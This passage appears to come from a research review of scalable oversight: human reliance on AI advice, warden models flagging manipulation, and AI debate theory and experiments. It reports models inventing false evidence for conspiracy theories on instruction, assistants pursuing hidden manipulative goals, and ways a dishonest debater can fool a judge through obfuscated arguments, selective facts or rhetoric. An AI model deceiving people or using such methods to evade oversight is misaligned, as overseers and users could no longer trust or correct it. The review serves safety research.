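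The last experiment compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Whether people were misled depended heavily on whether the model complied with instructions to increase belief in the theories. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, and 89% of its claims for the theories were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

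Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment went from 49% to 99% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, then down to 10% after the correction. But the correction came immediately, and from people who knew the model's claims were false. A developer whose supervisor has approved a false answer may have no reason to suspect it needs correcting.

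### People doing a supervisor's work

The participants in these experiments could do little except talk to the model, whereas people who check AI output for a living can search for sources and know that checking is their job. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of work in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where raters decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker doing the same task was more accurate overall (87.7% to the raters' 75.1%). But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5% and the raters did better.

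Human judgement should be most useful in these cases, so Jain and colleagues tested nine displays meant to help people judge them. They showed each display to a separate group of about 72 raters and split the results by whether the AI's own verdict was right.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
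| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (not a significant change) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Worse |
| Two full cases for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

The fullest displays helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no significant gain overall. The AI's errors misled raters even though the researchers had warned them in several places that its summary and evidence could do so. Only quoted evidence raised overall accuracy significantly. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could be informative even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This fact-checker's mistakes were unintentional,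 but a deceptive model could choose its quotations selectively, as GPT-4o did with facts about conspiracies.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped them significantly with the difficult sentences, and the display with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score now made them less accurate overall. An aid that helps novices may make people less accurate once they have learned to do the task.

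Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, extended this work to science questions, long documents and the detection of deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right and 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

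Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, but where the model was wrong, people were no less accurate with it than they would have been alone. More precisely, they could accept a correct answer from the model but could not reliably reject an incorrect one. They tended to settle on its first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

The same study tried splitting each question into smaller ones and giving people those where the model had low confidence. This helped people with long documents but did not help them detect deception. For a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Because the model chose the sub-questions, people never got to judge whether the AI was being deceptive.

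*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model was right on three quarters of the questions. People's accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them less inclined to adopt the model's answer but made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, they were more accurate where the model was wrong.

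The second experiment allowed much more checking. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same model. Those with the list finished with 73% accuracy and those without it with 74%, so on average neither group did better than if they had simply believed the model, whose answers were 75% accurate. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. When the model was wrong, experts judged that at least one point on the list would probably have led a non-expert in the right direction, though often fewer than half of the points would.

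Reviewers did better in a study of court cases. Courts in Los Angeles receive thousands of requests each year for default judgments, which are rulings against people who have not responded to a claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built to check whether a debt-collection case meets the legal requirements. It gives a verdict, an explanation, and quotations highlighted in the original documents. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. The assistant raised their average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and helped them work about 26% faster.

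The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but showed some over-reliance. On the cases it got wrong, students who used it tended to do slightly worse than those who did not. Such losses were rare because the assistant was right 87–98% of the time, depending on the requirement. There were also few real defects to find. Two of the seven requirements had none, and assisted students found just one fewer wrong address than unassisted students. On inconsistent amounts, however, assisted students found 94% of the 18 defects, while unassisted students found 61%.

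### A fixed limit, or a badly designed display?

These results are consistent with two explanations of over-reliance. One is that people are poor at judging advice from a system that knows more than they do, however the system presents it. *Confirmation bias* cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the people, which is the situation scalable oversight has to deal with, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. The freelancers' results fit this explanation too, because neither 20 minutes of research nor a list of things to check made them better than the model.

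The other explanation is that designers show people the wrong things. Jain and colleagues kept the task and the AI the same and changed only the display, and wrong verdicts did significant harm with some displays but not others. They also cite work that treats over-reliance as a reasonable response to the effort of checking. If verifying an answer takes ten minutes and accepting it ten seconds, people will accept it more often, especially if it is usually right. Making people commit to an answer before they see the advice can reduce over-reliance. The court assistant instead made checking quick, because a reviewer could look at the highlighted line in a document and see whether it gave the right date.

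The court study and Jain and colleagues both tested an assistant that showed a verdict with reasons and evidence. Both found that people did worse when this kind of assistant was wrong, significantly so for Jain and colleagues' raters. The overall results differ mainly because the court assistant was wrong much less often than the fact-checker was on its hardest sentences. It also helped that the evidence for most court requirements was in a single file of about 55 pages, whereas checking a fact may mean searching the whole web and deciding which sources to believe.

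The evidence for the second explanation is good but limited. Changing the display can keep a wrong verdict from lowering people's accuracy, but none of Jain and colleagues' displays significantly raised accuracy when the verdict was wrong. The clearest sign that a display can also help people see the error is the exploratory result in *Confirmation bias*, where people read arguments for both answers. When Jain and colleagues showed two opposing cases, their raters did no better or worse than with no help, and may have ignored them. Better displays can therefore remove much of the harm, but there is little evidence yet that they let people catch the model's errors on questions people can't answer themselves.

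### A second model that warns the person

General warnings did not protect Jain and colleagues' raters, but a warning about a specific message might do better. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 people. Each did four tasks with an AI assistant, like choosing between two job candidates or deciding which files a coding agent could access. In two tasks the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. Half the participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them a private note when it suspected manipulation. The warden could not see the assistant's private reasoning or block its messages.

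Adding a warden reduced the success rate of manipulative assistants from 65.4% to 30.4%. The reduction was significant in three of the four tasks, but in the fourth, hiring, it could have been chance. The warden was a weaker model than the assistant it watched, as a trusted overseer often would be. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran over 16,000 simulated conversations with language models in place of people, in which wardens reduced the success rate of capable manipulators from 34.7% to 12.3%.

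The warnings also made people distrust honest assistants. When the assistant had no hidden goal, the warden reduced the share of people who made the appropriate choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, it often flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. If being manipulated and rejecting good advice are equally harmful, a warden with these error rates is worth having only when more than about one in five conversations is manipulative. Developers who expect manipulation to be rarer would need a warden with fewer false alarms, unless being manipulated would do much more harm than rejecting good advice.

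The tasks also made the warden's job fairly easy. Participants choosing between job candidates had both profiles, and those choosing an investment had the odds of each payoff, so after a warning they could recheck facts they understood. A supervisor who gets the same warning about a proof they can't follow has nothing comparable to recheck. They can accept or reject the proof, but the warning doesn't help them find the error.

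## Whether opposing arguments favour the truth

An opponent in a debate has to do more than warn the judge, because it wins only by saying what is wrong and convincing the judge of it. Irving and colleagues rest their case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this is true. The claim needs four premises:

- The argument for a false answer has a flaw somewhere.
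- An opponent as capable as the liar can find the flaw.
- The opponent can show the flaw to the judge before the debate ends.
- The judge recognises the flaw on seeing it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which all four hold. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes only the step that calls a library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the documented one. The judge now only has to look up a version number and never needs to read the rest of the program.

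Irving and colleagues illustrate the power of this narrowing with a debate about how many primes there are below 2^20, which is about a million. Alice gives a total and says how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round.

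More generally, they prove that perfectly played debates let a judge with limited computing time decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who checks answers without an opponent's help can decide only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. They call the result an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

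The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a small image classifier as the judge. It had to identify a handwritten digit from six lit pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two programs then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and the judge sided with the honest program 88.9% of the time. The dishonest program could pick whichever false digit was easiest to defend, but had to name it at the start. When it could switch digits during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time.

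### Lies without a false step

Irving and colleagues themselves describe a lie with no specific flaw for an opponent to point out. Suppose the question is how a random process will turn out, and Alice answers by simulating it. She picks the outcome of each random step to suit her. Each step is plausible, so Bob can't call any of them wrong, but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob may be able to find some quantity that drifts in a way chance wouldn't produce, though Irving and colleagues doubt he always can.

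People can also mislead with true statements, as GPT-4o did when it used suggestive facts to argue for conspiracy theories. Barnes and Christiano met this problem in *Debate update* when they tested debates between people. Their format made debaters choose one claim to dispute in the next round, so the honest debater had nothing to choose when a misleading argument contained only true claims. They added a question about which answer the claims supported taken together, so that the honest debater could dispute the inference.

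The premise therefore holds if bad inferences and unrepresentative choices of facts count as flaws. But the judge must then weigh a whole body of evidence, which is much harder than looking up a version number.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for another problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes an argument so long that neither side knows which step fails, though both know the conclusion is false. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

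Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is easy to prove composite and very hard to factor. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which claim was false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would work, since the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. However, they could construct less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying.

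A dishonest debater can pick a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. The debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, so an equally capable opponent may not know either. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that an honest argument contains an error somewhere.

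This undermines the PSPACE result, which relied on debaters who could search for the flaw without limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even for systems that involve chance, but the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person can judge. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in that form can be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the version an AI could check is short.

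Prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach a question the judge can answer. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give both subclaims middling probabilities, and Alice can't say which is too low without knowing where the factors are.

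They prove that Bob needs little more computing power than Alice to do this, so on average a false argument loses even if nobody can find its flaw. But some true arguments lose too. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps and needs all of them. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 90% chance, but if he gives each step 99%, that falls to 37%. Alice would have to convince the judge of a difference of less than one percentage point per step.

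The protocol therefore accepts a true claim only if Alice can find a "stable" argument for it, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. For a claim about a program, she might supply so many tests that doubts about any one of them hardly matter. Obfuscation makes this protocol less useful but does not lead it to accept false claims. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in how an earlier version of the proof defined stability.

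The proof assumes that the judge answers the final small questions correctly and that the players have already learned to play well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this well. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters acted as prover and estimator on questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. Neither role clearly improved. The 1-billion-parameter estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover's reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

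Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions broke down, since the estimator's probabilities were unreliable, the subclaims drifted and the final verdicts were noisy. They also say in the abstract that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements show that the prover hardly changed from its starting point. They updated it only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds of training. They don't consider the result a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The result is evidence that small models don't easily learn this game, but it is little guide to what larger ones would do.

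### Too little time to show the flaw

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model to find out when the most persuasive answer is the true one. In their model, the world is a long list of features, and the true answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$, then take turns to reveal features, $N$ each. They can't lie about a feature, because an opponent could point this out and the judge could check. The judge starts with correct prior beliefs, updates them perfectly, and ends with an estimate $\hat f$. The first debater's score is

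$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the judge's estimate to end up close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

If the true answer depends on no more than $N$ features, the judge reaches it because an honest debater can reveal them all. If it depends on even one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose a judge must decide whether all ten parts of a machine work. They do, but the judge initially gives each part a 50% chance of working. With five turns, the honest debater can show that five parts work, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the whole machine a 1 in 32 chance of working, although nobody has said anything false and the judge has made no mistake.

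A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely-looking problem that has an equally unlikely-looking solution, so that its opponent has to use a turn to explain the solution.

The truth does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Both sides then use their strongest points first, and the judge's error depends only on the difference in strength between the points each side had no time to make. But that difference can be large. Suppose ten weak points each double the odds of an answer, and three strong points against it each divide the odds by eight. If the odds start even, all the evidence together favours the answer 2 to 1. But if each side has time for only three points, the judge hears three of the weak points and all of the strong ones, and the odds are 64 to 1 against the answer.

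Sometimes the opponent has time but can't explain the flaw in terms the judge understands. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters can reduce even advanced mathematics to steps a person can check by their logical form, without knowing what all the words mean. They expect readers to be uneasy about this. Barnes and Christiano add that an expert's confidence often comes from experience, which may not translate into an argument a layperson could check.

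The rules can also forbid the best reply. In the digit experiment, the judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8. An honest program could have disproved this by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a lit one, but the rules allowed it to reveal only lit pixels.

### Judges who miss the flaw

Irving and colleagues worry that people accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, whatever the logic. A judge may also be too forgiving. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, Alice should win under the paper's rules, but the judge may still side with Bob because of the moving one.

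Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric sways people who hear both sides. They had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side spoke at greater length, used jargon, committed logical fallacies or exploited the influence of early information. These rhetorical techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none had a significant effect by itself.

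The researchers kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off, so the average technique may have less effect. They also rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never responded to the new rhetoric or pointed out any fallacies it introduced. The experiment shows that rhetoric works on people who hear both sides, but not that it still works when an opponent exposes it. Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulative side, but they chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so exposing the rhetoric might help.

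The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, so overall they did little better than chance. Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large effect of speaking order as a sign that a debate isn't tracking the truth. Here, though, the difference could come from the stories themselves, because there were only four and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The stories were also difficult, since the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often thought guilty.

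### Experiments with a hidden text

From 2022 to 2024, researchers mostly tested debate with questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other had to defend a wrong one. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, people played all the roles, and debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with a single consultant, but debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the humans making the arguments.

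*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported stronger results. The debaters and consultants were language models that could quote the story. A program marked which quotations were genuine, and judges were told to trust only those. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. To keep the comparison fair, debates and consultancies had the same number of rounds and the same 900-word limit.

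| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text, while consultancy closed about 13%.

Khan and colleagues also made the arguing models more persuasive by having each one write up to 16 versions of an argument and a second model pick the version most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did, because the selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one.

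Each debater had two Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players, which measured how persuasive it was when arguing for right answers and for wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is how often the copy with the right answer wins. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 Elo points for the right answer, and this advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

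This is probably because better debaters find more useful passages, and a story usually contains more passages that support the right answer. A persuasive consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave those passages out, but in a debate the opponent can quote them. So in this setting, more persuasive models are more likely to corrupt a judge who hears one side, but less likely to corrupt a judge who hears both. This might change if models were trained to win, rather than made more persuasive by picking the best of several arguments.

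### Removing the hidden text

A weak supervisor may lack information, like a judge who can't see a story, or may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with nine tasks. In three, only the debaters could see an article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science questions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from much weaker models to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

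When only the debaters could read the article, debate made judges more accurate than they were alone, though not as accurate as judges who could read it themselves. On tasks without a hidden article, debate helped judges moderately weaker than the debaters only slightly or not at all. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier work. Khan and colleagues had also found no benefit in a few tests without hidden text, where the judge was the same model as the debaters.

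In the earlier experiments, debate helped partly by giving the judge missing facts, which a program certified. On a mathematics problem, the judge already has the facts, and no program certifies the steps of the argument. The opponent still mattered in the story experiments, since consultants could also use certified quotations but raised the language model judge's accuracy by only 6 points. Kenton and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains: developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to judge debates. In 2026, researchers ran further experiments without hidden evidence, using newer models.

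Kenton and colleagues also let the strong model choose which answer to defend. They originally reported that judges believed a consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. In debates, judges did slightly worse than with a consultant when the strong model chose correctly, but much better when it chose wrongly. A reader pointed out that the weak judges would have scored higher by always trusting the consultant. The researchers then found that their code had mistakenly picked the consultant's side using the weak judge's own answer to the question instead of the strong model's. After they fixed this, weak judges with a consultant were about as accurate as the strong model answering alone, and more accurate than judges of debates, whose accuracy did not change.

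We would expect this result if the judges believed whatever the consultant told them. Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of questions and debate gives 80% accuracy whichever side the model prefers. A judge who always trusts the model will be right 90% of the time and will seem to do better without debate. If the model starts arguing for wrong answers half the time, that judge's accuracy falls to 50%, while debate still gives 80%. With these numbers, trusting the model works better only if it argues for wrong answers less than 20% of the time, and a supervisor who needs help may be unable to tell whether it does.

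### Assigned lies and real ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided which model would defend the wrong answer. In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters instead choose their own answers and may agree, so none of them has to lie.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that defending a wrong answer is only a lie if the debater believes it is wrong. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, with a weaker model as judge. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which fits the idea that lying is harder. But when another model compared arguments that the same debater had written for both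 sides, it rated the ones the debater did not believe higher in quality.

The questions had no true answers, so the result doesn't show that truth has an advantage. The judge was also a language model. If it shared the debaters' moral views, they would have won more often with the positions they believed even if they argued both sides equally well. When Carro and colleagues told models that the judge would probably disagree with them and let them choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. This is discouraging for the original proposal, which relies on models freely choosing honesty.

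Instructing a model to lie is an imperfect test of deception. It probably makes the judge's task too easy in some ways, because the dataset supplies the wrong answer. A deceptive model could choose which questions to lie about and which falsehood is easiest to defend. Of the experiments here, only the digit game let the liar choose its falsehood. Models trained to be honest might also lie less skilfully on instruction than a model with its own reasons to deceive.

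Experiments that assign a debater to lie also leave out almost all honest mistakes. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Such sincere mistakes are rare in the story experiments because both debaters can read the story.

### What an opponent can catch

An opponent is most useful when it knows something the other side has left out or got wrong, and the judge can check it. The opponent's knowledge therefore limits what it can catch. Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong, so that neither can tell lies the other can't refute. The easy way to arrange this is to use the same model for both, but two copies of a model share its mistakes. In the code review, if the model wrongly believes that the production system runs the documented version of the library, neither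 copy will mention the version number, and the judge will have no reason to look it up.

Ordering one copy of the model to argue the other side helps a little, because it has to look for objections it would not otherwise have considered. It may find a good one even though it doesn't believe the conclusion. But the debate can lead to the right answer only if one side is defending it. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. could guarantee that because they took their questions from datasets with known answers. If nobody knows the answer, both debaters may defend wrong ones, and even a perfect judge can only pick the better of the two.

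Developers could use two different models, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes. But they would be harder to match in strength, and if one were stronger, it might win with arguments that the other can't refute.

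## Whether a weak judge checks an argument or takes it on trust

Even if an opponent finds the flaw in an answer and explains it clearly, the judge still has to decide whether to check the explanation or trust it. Suppose a program has to print how many points on a grid someone must block for a given number n, and the opponent says that it fails when n is 0. The judge can check this by tracing the program, which sets m to 1, doubles m while it is smaller than n, and prints 4 times m. When n is 0, the doubling never starts, so the program prints 4. The right answer is 1, because only the origin needs blocking. After checking, the judge can reject the program without relying on the opponent's honesty or competence.

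Alternatively, the judge can treat the criticism as testimony, writing that the critic has found a failing input and rejecting the program on that basis. Both methods give the right verdict here, and their verdicts differ only when the critic is wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports this case. The critic said that the program would print 0, a mistake that would not have misled a judge that traced the code. The judge, a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20B, didn't trace the code, but it didn't accept the critic's claim either. It wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for n = 0, which the program doesn't have, and then approved the program with a confidence of 0.99. A judge that doesn't check may therefore end up trusting either side.

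### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a strong model and a weaker judge from the same family. The strong model wrote an answer. In consultancy, it then always defended that answer to the judge. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then the two copies discussed it. The judge saw the whole problem. The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to determine which answers were correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

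The strong models solved most of the problems, so a judge that approved everything would have looked fairly accurate. The researchers therefore used a score called macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For each label, precision is how often the judge is right when it uses that label, and recall is the share of answers deserving the label that receive it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that approves them all is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378.

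| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, in consultancy | Judge checked, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
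| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The first Qwen gain depended partly on the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the strong model's defence and construct its own test. The judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one correct program, it described an error that the previous line prevented. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points.

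More text in general doesn't explain the gains. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant made no significant difference to one Qwen judge and made the other worse. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict on 94–99% of problems whether or not they saw the later speeches. The theory of debate, by contrast, relies on a long exchange to narrow the dispute.

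Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the judge, working alone, at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.
- The judge checks what the critic says.

In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was either no better than the judge or better by less than a point. These judges also checked less once a critic appeared. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate of checking fell from 67–82% in the two versions of consultancy to 16–31% in the two versions of debate. Its score hardly changed, because the critic it now checked less often was about as accurate as it was.

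The checking rates cover only verdicts that the judge got right. One model, Claude Opus, decided from the transcripts whether the judge had done its own work, and no human reviewed its decisions. The drop in gpt-oss-20B's rate is too large to be sampling error, but the percentages are approximate.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general law. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so some other effect of capability could explain the result.

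*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems. The gpt-oss pair, which had not gained from debate on programs, did gain on these. But its judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.682 after reading the strong model's defence of it, and 0.746 after a debate, so debate only undid the harm caused by the one-sided argument. The two Qwen judges also scored lower on mathematics after reading a defence than after reading the answer alone.

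A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges that use both labels about equally often. This could inflate debate's score relative to consultancy's, because consultancy makes judges approve more often. The researchers responded by reporting plain accuracy, and debate still beat consultancy by 8 to 11 points on that measure in the three pairs that had originally shown gains.

### Importing the critic's mistakes

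In those three pairs, judges that saw the critic's view had macro-F1 scores within 3 points of the critic's. A judge could score this close to the critic by checking every objection properly or by copying the critic, which would give it the critic's errors as well as its skill.

When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was also the critic, the score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but the score in debate only rose from 0.833 to 0.837. This suggests that judges contribute little of their own in debate, since otherwise a better judge should have produced a better score.

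The critics' errors were mostly missed faults. In the Gemini pair, the critic endorsed a wrong answer on 8.3% of puzzles and objected to a right one on 0.8%. After debate, the judge approved a wrong answer on 8.3% and rejected a right one on 0%. The critic and judge also had similar error rates in the other two pairs that gained. This does not prove that critic and judge erred on the same puzzles, but the Opus pair shows how a critic's missed fault could mislead the judge. Seeing the critic's opening view, rather than the answer alone, made that judge 33.3 percentage points more likely to approve a right answer and 8.5 points more likely to approve a wrong one. The first effect was larger, so the judge improved overall.

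When critics missed a fault, they had usually accepted the first model's interpretation of the problem and checked the answer against it. Critics invented faults less often, in 1–2% of puzzles and 3–11% of programs. In one case, a critic traced a correct program but left out the line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the other model pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who trusted the critic would have rejected the program.

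The June update gives more direct evidence of the judges' dependence on the critic. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check for itself. This seems to conflict with the 98% checking rate in the table, but a judge can produce pages of working that follow the critic's reasoning step by step. However, a judge that only copied would never be right when the critic was wrong, and some of the gap in recall is probably because problems the critic gets wrong are harder for the judge too.

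### People and models reading the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues, who gave AI judges true and false beliefs, also tested 507 people. The main comparison is between 92 who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Each person judged one question about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules, before and after the debate or consultation. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments.

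People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rates of helpful and harmful switches give a fuller comparison. The models in this table had no assigned beliefs.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41% | 44% |
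| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |

The consultant corrected slightly more of people's wrong answers than the debates did. But it turned right answers into wrong ones just as readily, as would happen if people tended to accept whatever it argued. Debate's advantage was that people kept most of their right answers. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate, which would be harmful if developers kept only the confident judgements for training.

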